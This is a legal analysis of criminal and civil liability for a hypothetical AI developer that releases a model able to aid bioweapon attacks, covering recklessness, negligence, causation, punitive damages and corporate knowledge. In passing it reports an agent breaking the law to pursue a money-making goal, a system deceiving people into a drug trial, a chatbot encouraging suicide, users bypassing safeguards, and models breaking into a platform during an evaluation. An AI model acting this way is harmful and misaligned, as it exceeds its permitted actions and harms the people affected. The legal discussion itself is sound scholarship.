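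The comparison is imperfect because the drunk-driving rate comes from counting crashes, while an estimate of bioterrorism risk is largely a guess about how many people would attempt an attack and how far they would get. Northfold could call an expert who put the chance at 1 in 100,000. The prosecutor could reply that manslaughter requires a risk of only one death, and that small attacks are more likely than large ones. If management thought there was a 1-in-200 chance of an attack that killed anybody, that is the more useful number. A court that followed *Hall* could reasonably leave this question to the jury, but one that used a 5% threshold would dismiss the charge.

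### Benefits, competitors and partial safeguards

Even a very large risk can be justified. The Code's reporter gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient because there is no safer chance of saving them. Northfold's risk is harder to justify because the victims of an attack may never have used the model, whereas the surgeon's patient stands to gain from the risk they bear. Northfold also had the safer option of delaying the release, as its testers had asked.

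The company was choosing between releasing the model now and releasing it eight weeks later, so only the benefits lost in those eight weeks count, though the company might point to everything the model will do for medicine and education. Those lost benefits could be large if hospitals urgently needed the model, but for most users they would be limited to somewhat better answers for two months.

Northfold could make two arguments based on a competitor's imminent launch. The first is that waiting would have lost it customers, which explains why it took the risk but does little to justify exposing strangers to it. The second is that the competitor's model would soon have given an attacker the same help, so Northfold's release added little danger. This could be a serious argument if the other model were as capable and as easy to misuse. If the competitor's safeguards worked, an attacker would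 still have preferred Northfold's model. And if both companies could rely on the argument, each could excuse itself by pointing to the other. Jurors might still hesitate to call the release a gross deviation if every leading developer behaved the same way, although the Code's standard is the conduct of a law-abiding person, not that of an average competitor.

Safeguards can help Northfold even if they fail. In *Farmer*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that officials who respond reasonably to a known risk are not liable if the harm happens anyway. The biology filter would help Northfold little, because management knew that testers had beaten it in days. But suppose the company had also checked users' identities and monitored their requests, reducing the chance of the outbreak from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The expected deaths from release would then be two, and waiting for the full safeguards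 would prevent only one of them. A $9 million delay would therefore cost $9 million per life saved instead of $1 million, which makes indifference harder to prove. But the same measures would also show that Northfold had taken the danger seriously, so its executives could hardly claim to have been unaware of it.

### Suspicion without a test

In variant A, a chief executive who cancelled the evaluation while putting the chance of danger at 10% is probably not willfully blind, but she may be reckless. Under the Code, a person can be reckless about whether a fact exists as well as about whether a result will follow, and someone who suspects a danger is aware of a risk.

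If a dangerous model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of the outbreak, and there is a 10% chance that this model is dangerous, the overall chance is the product, 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 potential victims, that is still one expected death. Jurors using a sliding scale could find the risk substantial, especially since she could have learned much more from a six-week study. The evidence is weaker than in variant B, where the same calculation gives ten expected deaths and the testers had already finished testing.

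Her reason for cancelling matters much less than it does for willful blindness. If she put the chance at 70% and cancelled only to save time, she knowingly ran a risk seven times as large as in the 10% case. Saving time matters only as a possible justification for that risk. An executive who dismissed the biologists as worriers, and really believed there was no danger, would have a defense to recklessness but not necessarily to negligence.

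When willful blindness cannot be proved, proving recklessness is not always enough. Proof that a defendant took a serious risk would not satisfy a statute against *knowingly* releasing a dangerous model.

### Keeping a dangerous model available

If a developer learns of the danger only after releasing a model, that knowledge cannot make the release reckless, because the mental state must accompany the conduct. Keeping the model available after learning of the danger may, however, be a new reckless act.

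The *Model Penal Code* allows liability for a failure to act only if the statute defining the crime says an omission is sufficient or another law imposes a duty to act. A developer that serves the model from its own computers has difficulty relying on this rule, because it runs the servers, accepts payment and returns answers, all of which are acts it could stop. A prosecutor could date the recklessness from the day management understood the new evidence and chose to keep the service running. Some time to investigate or build a fix might be reasonable, depending on how grave the danger is and whether the company can disable the risky feature in the meantime.

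After an open release, the developer can only stop distributing the weights and warn people. Continuing to offer the download is an act, but failing to warn people about copies already in circulation is an omission, so a prosecutor would need to show that the developer had a legal duty to warn. The evidence available before release is therefore especially important.

### Ford, two dogs and a self-driving car

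These sources report no prosecution resembling variant B, so lawyers draw analogies to older technologies and, in one case, to dogs. Just Security discusses three examples.

In *State v. Ford Motor Co.*, Indiana prosecutors charged the carmaker with reckless homicide after a Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and left it unfixed to save money. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. The case shows that prosecutors can charge a company with homicide over a product's design, even if nobody at the company wanted to hurt anyone. It does not establish how much an executive must know, because a jury's acquittal creates no legal rule. A prosecutor in variant B would have the written objection and the test results, but would also have to address the role of a user who set out to kill, which the Pinto case did not involve.

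*People v. Knoller* involved more explicit warnings. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large Presa Canario dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People told her the dogs had killed livestock and advised her to muzzle and train them. In about 30 incidents, the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs, and Knoller admitted she was not strong enough to hold them. She continued to walk them unmuzzled until they killed a neighbour in the hallway. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, involuntary manslaughter and keeping a mischievous animal that killed someone.

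The murder charge required "implied malice", a more serious mental state than ordinary recklessness. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that count because he thought Knoller had to know that a death was highly probable. An appeals court thought that consciously risking serious injury was enough. The California Supreme Court rejected both tests and held that she had to be aware of endangering another person's life. The trial court reinstated the murder conviction in 2008.

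That ruling helps with low-probability risks, because even a murder conviction doesn't require the defendant to have thought death was likely. Its facts are harder to apply to Northfold. Knoller had repeatedly seen the dogs misbehave and was holding the leash, while Northfold had one bad evaluation and was not present at the attack. According to Just Security, a developer would be most exposed if it received repeated, credible warnings that people were using its model for specific and imminent harm, and chose not to add feasible, widely recognised safeguards. Northfold would resemble Knoller more closely if it had ignored attempted attacks that followed the release.

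In the third case, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and did not charge its engineers. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television programme and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Their decision suggests that prosecutors may prefer a defendant who was close to the accident and whose lapse is easy to explain, which in variant B would be the attacker. However, it binds no other prosecutor and does not establish that companies are immune when their software kills someone.

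### When a user or the model acts in between

For manslaughter, the prosecution must also prove that Northfold's release caused the deaths. It must first show that the attacker would not have succeeded without the release. The evaluation helps, but it shows only that the model improved volunteers' results on average. This attacker might have found the same information elsewhere. The prosecution would need his conversations with the model and evidence of what he could do beforehand.

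The second difficulty is that he chose to commit murder. A court may find an earlier actor's contribution too remote when someone else deliberately commits the crime, even if the crime would have been impossible without that contribution. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds that a developer could blame a user who bypassed its safeguards, much as a manufacturer may defend a product claim by showing that someone substantially altered the product. Northfold would struggle to claim the bypass was a surprise, because its own red-teamers had done the same thing. Its testers had also measured the danger of misuse by someone with little training. Those facts make the attack foreseeable, but a court might still hold only the murderer responsible.

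The problems are different when the model acts without a user's criminal instructions. Krook imagines someone telling an AI agent, which can carry out tasks with limited supervision, to "make me lots of money". The agent then sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Here the user is not a guilty party between the developer and the crime. Krook worries that the developer did not foresee the behaviour, which makes awareness harder to prove. If an evaluation had already shown the agent breaking the law to reach its goals, the developer's position would be closer to that of Knoller, who had plenty of warning about her dogs.

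### Endangerment without a death

A prosecutor who charges reckless endangerment does not have to prove that the release caused a death. The offense consists of creating the danger, so Northfold could be guilty as soon as it released the model, even if nobody misused it. Colorado, for example, has defined the offense as recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious bodily injury to another person. The prosecutor would still have to prove that Northfold was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and that releasing the model was a gross deviation from the expected standard of conduct.

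The penalties are small. Colorado's offense has carried up to six months in jail and a fine of at most $750. That might worry an executive but would be negligible for a large company.

It is also unclear whether endangering the public at large is enough. Gabriel (2018), writing for the Colorado Supreme Court, considered two occasions when a man drove drunk but, because of the traffic conditions, put no particular person at risk. The court ruled against the prosecutors, who had charged him with attempted reckless manslaughter and attempted assault. Those offenses differ from endangerment, but a developer could make the same argument. Before an attack, nobody can say whom Northfold's model has put in danger, and a prosecutor would have to persuade the court that a risk spread across millions of strangers counts as a risk to another person.

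## Civil liability: the duty to test and punitive damages

A chief executive who sincerely dismissed the biologists as worriers may have a defense to recklessness, but the victims' families could still sue Northfold for negligence. A court would compare the company with a reasonably careful developer, so Northfold can be liable for a danger it never noticed.

### What a careful developer would have found out

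The law treats a developer as having known about a danger if reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. This constructive knowledge is easier to prove than willful blindness because the plaintiff does not have to show that the developer suspected anything. Constructive knowledge is enough for negligence, but not for a crime or claim that requires actual knowledge.

Negligence law compares an AI developer with other people doing the same work. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeller knows, so ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. Neither would have to apply research that is not yet established practice.

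American courts expect more of manufacturers. The leading case is *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), which opened the way to mass litigation over asbestos. Clarence Borel installed insulation for 33 years, breathing asbestos dust, and died of the resulting disease before his case came to trial. The manufacturers argued that they could not have foreseen the danger to insulation workers. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product, keep up with the science, and test what it sells, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved". There was evidence that none of the defendants had tested how their products affected the workers who installed them, and the court upheld the verdict for Borel's widow.

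Under that rule, Northfold could not defend itself by saying that its executives knew no biology, and a model that might help someone start an epidemic would need far more testing than one that suggests recipes. *Borel* was a product case about a failure to warn, and AI models may not count as products, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily to ordinary negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that a company could plausibly be liable if it released a system without carefully evaluating the potential for misuse and a criminal then used it to build a destructive computer worm.

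Industry practice helps determine how much testing is enough. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. That weakens Northfold's position, because it cancelled a study that its own framework required. Following custom is not a complete defense, since a whole industry can be too lax. Choi suggests that AI developers might instead be judged by the customs of their field, as doctors are, because experts disagree so much about good practice. Northfold would then need to show that a respectable part of the field would have skipped the study too.

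Jurors can also weigh the cost of a test against the harm it would probably have prevented. Take the earlier example, in which releasing a dangerous model leads to ten expected deaths. Suppose a reasonable developer would have read the memo and put the chance that the model was dangerous at 50%, which makes five expected deaths. If the study had an 80% chance of detecting the danger, and better safeguards would then have removed nine-tenths of the risk, it would have saved 5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 3.6 lives on average. At $13 million per life, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation has used, that is worth about $47 million. On these numbers, skipping the study was negligent if the study and the resulting delays would have cost less. Delaying a very profitable launch could cost more, but jurors do not have to follow the arithmetic.

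### Proving that the missing test mattered

Even if the families prove that Northfold should have run the study, they must also prove that running it would have prevented the attack. This is usually the hardest part of a case about a missing test. The families must show that the study would have detected the capability, that Northfold would have responded to the result, and that the response would have stopped this particular attacker.

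A chain of events can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If the chances of the steps are 80%, 80% and 75%, and each figure assumes that the earlier steps happened, the chance that the study would have prevented the attack is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 48%. The families would narrowly fail to show that prevention was more likely than not.

They can often strengthen the first step by having experts run the missing test on the same model after the attack. Northfold would reply that the experts used better methods than its testers had at the time. The third step depends on what else the attacker could have done. He might have waited for the improved model and beaten its filter anyway, or switched to a competitor's model.

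The second step is to establish what Northfold would have done with a bad result. Its framework suggests that it would have held the model back, but its lawyers might argue that management would have released it anyway, as in variant B, so the study would have changed nothing. In the English case *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a two-year-old who was struggling to breathe, and she said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords held that this defence could defeat the claim only if not using a tube would itself have been a reasonable decision. The family lost because experts supported that decision. Northfold would find it much harder to show that ignoring a bad result would have been reasonable.

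According to Ramakrishnan, the law professor Gabriel Weil expects this part of the proof to defeat many claims against AI developers. Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates how often judges relax this requirement. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, nobody can be sure the victim would have read the warning, so many courts presume he would have heeded it.

Two of the cases Ramakrishnan cites are particularly useful to Northfold's victims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind then happens, jurors may infer that the negligence caused it. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned unseen in a motel pool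 that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths, partly because the family had no witness, and a lifeguard would have been one.

The families could make the same argument about Northfold's cancelled study, which would have produced the evidence they are missing. The study was about biological misuse, the same kind of harm that occurred. They might still lose, because Northfold had broken only its own policy, whereas the motel had broken a safety statute. But Ramakrishnan finds that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of negligence is strong, so the biologists' memo would help the families on both negligence and causation.

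The European Union's new Product Liability Directive contains a similar leniency. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

The attacker's own crime is less of an obstacle to civil liability than to a manslaughter conviction. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to relieve a defendant of liability for a third party's misuse only if that misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have publicly warned of serious misuse. Some courts have still protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings. A 2008 Florida decision cited by Ramakrishnan may be a closer precedent for Northfold. It held that those who possess anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

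### Whether negligence covers behaviour nobody could predict

Weil would rather make developers strictly liable. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether she was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether her trip was worth the risk or whether she needed such a heavy car. He expects courts to be equally narrow with AI developers, asking whether they used well-established safety techniques but not whether they should have built the system. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, written before OpenAI released GPT-5, Weil predicts that the company would probably escape liability if it ran all the standard tests and a criminal then bypassed the safeguards to run a huge scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

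Some dangerous behaviour may also be impossible to predict or prevent with current science. In those cases, Weil argues, there is no reasonable precaution that a court could say the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have decided not to release the model. He quotes Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, people should not play there. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts rarely question the decision to take an ordinary car trip, but points out that society tolerates the risks of driving and does not similarly tolerate the release of an AI system that may do serious harm.

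He is right that negligence can cover the decision to release, but it is less certain how often courts will use it that way. A drug that nobody should take is an extreme case, whereas a dangerous AI model may be very useful to most people. Northfold's critics can name a specific precaution it skipped, which is the study in variant A and the stronger safeguards in variant B, so the dispute matters little to its case. It matters a great deal to a developer that ran every known test, found nothing alarming and released a model that later caused terrible harm.

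Strict liability would be simpler for that developer's victims. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that has drafted a model bill, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the relevant decisions are hidden inside a few companies. American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil considers training a frontier model clearly uncommon, because it takes so much computing power, but expects argument about the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks this is a perfect example, but concedes that the doctrine has traditionally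 covered physical injury and property damage, not stolen data.

Ramakrishnan expects courts to resist strict liability because they have usually applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and because dangerous capabilities may soon be common. He also thinks strict liability would make models less helpful, because a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused accurate information about drug doses would train its model to refuse many harmless questions. Weil (2024) proposes subsidies to reward the public benefits of AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentive to refuse a particular question.

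Courts could apply different liability rules to different kinds of AI harm, as *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes.

### Treating a clear malfunction as evidence of negligence

Ramakrishnan proposes a middle course for when the model's behaviour is itself damning, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. The family would still sue for negligence, but proof that the model had clearly malfunctioned would be enough to get the case to a jury, which could find the developer negligent without expert evidence about how it had trained or tested the model. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Both versions build on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the rule that lets jurors infer negligence from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. Victims would benefit because many of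 the experts who could testify for them have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

Ramakrishnan offers several definitions of a malfunction: the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, violates a clear expectation of safety, or acts against the developer's specific intentions. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, objects to using the developer's intentions in product cases. Developers give their systems goals such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from what they intended. If every such departure led to strict liability, the law would impose a "perfection tax" on companies for adding safety measures. This objection applies less to Ramakrishnan's proposal, because a developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

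It is unclear whether the proposal would help Northfold's victims. If the attacker openly asked for a weapon and the model helped him, it malfunctioned under any of these definitions. If he posed as a vaccine researcher, the model may not have malfunctioned, because a human expert might have innocently given him the same help.

### When the damages would bankrupt the developer

Ramakrishnan's other argument against strict liability is about disasters too large for any company to pay for. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, taking more care gives the company some chance of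 persuading a jury that it is not liable.

In a second example, the developer has $5 billion in assets and the possible disaster would cost $200 billion. Without safety measures, the risk of disaster is 2%. The table lists Ramakrishnan's three options, and the last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability |
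|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so a 1% risk has an expected cost of $50 million to the developer but $2 billion to society. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic measures. A negligence rule works better if a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, because the developer could then spend $50 million and owe nothing.

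But the comprehensive measures are by far the best for society, because they prevent another $800 million in expected harm for an extra $150 million. If a court required them, the developer would still expect to spend less by buying only the basic measures and risking bankruptcy, at an expected cost of $60 million instead of $200 million. A negligence rule therefore reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, and Ramakrishnan himself concludes that liability cannot replace regulation for harms this large.

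### Punitive damages

Unlike compensation, punitive damages depend on the defendant's state of mind. Section 908(2) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* allows them for outrageous conduct that shows an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". English courts are stricter. Under *Rookes v. Barnard* (1964), a private company generally faces such damages only if it calculated that its profit would exceed the compensation it might have to pay.

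In California, where several leading AI developers are based, section 3294 of the Civil Code requires "oppression, fraud, or malice" for punitive damages. Malice includes "despicable" conduct carried out with a "willful and conscious disregard" of others' rights or safety, even if the defendant did not intend harm. The plaintiff must prove at least one of the three by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

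A company pays punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, authorised it, approved it afterwards, or knew the employee was unfit and employed them anyway in conscious disregard of others' safety. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial discretion over corporate policy, so a senior title alone is not enough.

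In variant B, Northfold's officers knowingly overrode the testers, so the families have a strong claim to punitive damages. If a junior product manager had hidden the testers' objection from the officers, Northfold might owe only compensation. In variant A, the claim to punitive damages depends on whether the chief executive knew she was taking a serious risk when she cancelled the study.

California does not allow punitive damages in a family's own wrongful death claim, but the victim's estate can seek them if the victim lived for a time after the injury, as people usually do after an infection.

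### Grimshaw v. Ford

The best-known award of this kind came from another fire in a Ford Pinto, the model in the Indiana homicide prosecution. In 1972, Lily Gray's Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind, rupturing the fuel tank and setting the Pinto on fire. Gray died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns.

Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable. The appeal court listed possible improvements, including a package costing $15.30 per car that would have protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. There was evidence that managers who knew the test results had gone ahead with production. In 1978, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million as a condition of refusing Ford a new trial,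 and the appeal court upheld that figure in 1981.

Ford argued that malice required an intention to injure someone, but the appeal court held that conscious disregard of the probability of injury was enough. It condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". The ruling creates a problem for careful developers, because negligence law itself invites them to compare costs and risks. A spreadsheet that valued the lives of outbreak victims at $13 million each might be evidence that a developer had thought hard about safety, but a jury could treat it as proof that the company had knowingly sacrificed lives for profit.

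### Limits on the size of the award

The original *Grimshaw* award would probably also be unconstitutional today. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate due process. Courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and that when compensation is substantial, the limit might be an equal amount. The jury had awarded Grimshaw punitive damages of about 50 times his compensation, which the judge reduced to 1.4 times.

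If Northfold's victims received $40 million in compensation, these guidelines would suggest punitive damages of between $40 million and $360 million. The lower figure could be less than the company earned by launching on time.

Weil wants much larger awards in near misses, where an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. He imagines a system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, causing each of them $100,000 in harm. Jurors find that deploying it created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $2 billion. He would give each participant $20 million in punitive damages, so that the developer pays for the risk while it is still solvent.

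That is 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts dislike such ratios, and that current law requires malice or recklessness, which he thinks victims could rarely prove. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is another obstacle, because the U.S. Supreme Court held that jurors may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Most of Weil's $2 billion is for the risk to those people. He suggests that state courts or legislatures could reform the law of punitive damages, but neither can override the constitutional limits. The plan would also need enough near misses. Weil estimates that 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe would let punitive damages address harms 1,000 times larger than anyone could insure, but that ten would probably be too few.

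### What insurance will not cover

A developer can usually insure against its own negligence, although Ramakrishnan notes that the range of possible misuse makes AI risks hard to insure. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code stops insurers from covering losses that the insured causes by a "wilful act". In *Peterson v. Superior Court* (1982), a drunk-driving case, the California Supreme Court held that insurance could still cover compensation for harm caused recklessly, but not punitive damages. Some other states let companies insure against punitive damages.

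If variant B happened in California, Northfold's insurer might therefore have to compensate the victims, and the company might have to pay any punitive damages itself. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A company that could neither find affordable cover nor raise enough capital to do without it could not deploy its model. Insurers would then have a reason to demand the missing study before launch.

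## When a company counts as knowing

In the variants so far, the same few people at Northfold received the warning and decided whether to release the model. In a large company, the person who understands a danger may never speak to the person who approves the launch, so a court may have to decide whose knowledge to treat as the company's.

Suppose an engineer on Northfold's red team finds that the finished model gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon, and reports this in writing. The manager in charge of safety testing changes the finding to "some uplift on certain tasks" and forwards the report to the chief executive, who approves the release without opening it. Suppose also that the statute imagined earlier is in force, making it a federal crime to knowingly release a model with this capability.

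### Finding one guilty employee

U.S. federal courts attribute crimes to companies through *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The rule goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). A railroad had secretly refunded part of its published rate for carrying sugar to Detroit to keep a dealer there from switching to shipping by water. The railroad argued that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The Court upheld fines of $108,000 and ruled that courts could treat a corporation as knowing what its agents did within their authority.

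The guilty employee can be junior. But the prosecution must prove every element of the crime, including the mental state, against at least one person, as three defence lawyers explain in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026). Northfold's engineer knew about the capability but did not release the model, and the chief executive released it without knowing, so neither of them committed the crime.

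The case against the manager is stronger. Under federal law, a person who willfully causes someone else to carry out a criminal act is punishable as if they had done it themselves, even if the other person is innocent. If the manager toned down the report to get the model approved, he may be criminally liable for the release. Northfold may then be liable too, because he was doing his job and the company gained from the launch. This argument fails if he honestly thought the engineer was exaggerating.

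The victims' families have an easier task, because an employer generally has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work. The families could argue that the manager edited the report carelessly or that the chief executive should have read it. California's managing-agent rule would matter only if they also sought punitive damages.

### Adding together what employees know

Prosecutors have sometimes tried to show that a company knew something by combining what several employees knew, so that they don't have to find one guilty person. The main authority for this is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but did not. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee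 knew one part of the reporting requirement, and two others knew the remaining parts, "the bank knows them all". The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies routinely divide knowledge among departments, and upheld the bank's conviction.

On this approach, a court would combine the engineer's finding with the chief executive's decision. Northfold would then count as knowing both what the model could do and that it was releasing the model, so jurors might convict the company even if they thought every individual was innocent.

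The case supports that result less than it seems to. The bank's crime required willfulness, meaning an intention to break the law, and combining several people's innocent knowledge does not produce a guilty intention. The court relied on testimony that a head teller knew one of the withdrawals was reportable and filed nothing because the man was "a good customer", although the jury had acquitted her of aiding the bank's crime. Nyquist and colleagues conclude that the court seemingly relied on ordinary *respondeat superior*. The jurors could also find willfulness from "flagrant organizational indifference". The judge told them to consider how the bank informed its staff about the law, checked their compliance and responded to information it received.

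The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected collective knowledge under the False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding the government. A contractor called SAIC had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reusing radioactively contaminated materials and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, although it also worked for companies involved in recycling such materials. The trial judge told jurors to pool the knowledge of all SAIC's employees. The appeals court set aside the fraud verdict because that instruction let jurors find that SAIC acted knowingly even if no individual knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

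Prosecutors had a similar experience with the California utility PG&E. They told a grand jury that it could rely on the actions of all the company's employees, and in 2015 a judge refused to dismiss the charges. At trial, however, the judge told jurors that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. The Justice Department has since become more cautious. Nyquist and colleagues report that in December 2025 two senior officials said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they can also charge an individual. The officials allowed for exceptions, but a federal case against Northfold would probably depend on the evidence against the manager.

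### Senior managers in English law

English courts traditionally required prosecutors to show that a company's "directing mind and will" had committed the crime, which in practice meant a member of the board. According to a British government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), this was unfair to small firms, where one or two directors often oversee everything. In a large company, responsibility was so widely shared that prosecutors struggled to find anyone who met the test. Northfold would have benefited from the old rule because its chief executive, whose state of mind would have counted as the company's, knew nothing.

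Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, widened the rule by making a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that job titles do not matter. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Unlike American prosecutors, English ones need not show that the crime was meant to benefit the company. Having reasonable procedures for preventing crime is not a defence either, as Hargreaves (2026) notes in *Section 250*. Prosecutors have been able to apply the same test to economic crimes since December 2023 but had brought no cases under it by May 2026, so it is hard to predict how they will use the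 section.

Northfold's manager is probably a senior manager if he runs safety testing for the whole company, but probably not if he supervises one team of six people. The engineer certainly isn't one. English prosecutors would still have to prove that the manager himself committed the offence, because they cannot combine his knowledge with the chief executive's decision under section 250.

### What executives and directors risk personally

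Some American statutes, mostly ones that protect the public from things like unsafe food and drugs, impose strict criminal liability. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of violating these statutes without having known about the violation. The best-known case is *United States v. Park* (1975). Inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse where Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain, stored food. Acme's president, John Park, had received a warning letter and said that he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. He was fined $250, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) notes that an officer has a defense if he can show that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

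Northfold's chief executive could have opened the report and delayed the launch, so she was not powerless. But the doctrine would not apply, because the imagined statute requires knowledge. She could be liable under the doctrine only if a legislature made releasing a dangerous model an offense regardless of fault.

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf. In *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court reviewed the settlement of such a suit against the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to their attention. Delaware's Supreme Court later held that directors are liable only if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or set one up and consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders must prove bad faith, so these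 claims rarely succeed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) survived a motion to dismiss because an ice cream maker's board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people.

If Northfold is a Delaware company and its board had set up a proper reporting system, the directors are probably not liable, since they did not know that the manager was distorting the reports. If test results never went to the board, the claim against them is much stronger, because misuse is as central a risk for Northfold as contamination is for an ice cream maker. A Delaware court held in 2023 that officers also owe a duty of oversight, so a chief executive who habitually ignored safety reports might be liable. Any damages would go to the company, not to the victims of the attack.

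### Whether a company can be built so that nobody responsible knows

Northfold might try to make the separation permanent by keeping all test results inside the testing team and having executives approve releases using a form that omits the results.

Someone has to design a structure that keeps executives from learning what testers find, and a court can examine that person's reasons. The D.C. Circuit rejected collective knowledge, but it said that a contractor's structure may help to show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if it kept the contractor from learning that its claims were false. A Senate committee wanted the False Claims Act to reach the "ostrich-like" conduct of executives who insulate themselves from what their subordinates know. But that statute expressly defines knowledge to include reckless disregard of the truth. If a criminal statute says only "knowingly", the prosecution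 would have to prove willful blindness, which would be difficult if an executive had isolated the testers two years before the model existed.

Northfold might also have an innocent explanation. Detailed results about biological weapons are hazardous in themselves, so a careful developer limits who can read them. This is a good reason to withhold laboratory methods from the chief executive, but not the conclusion that the model is dangerous.

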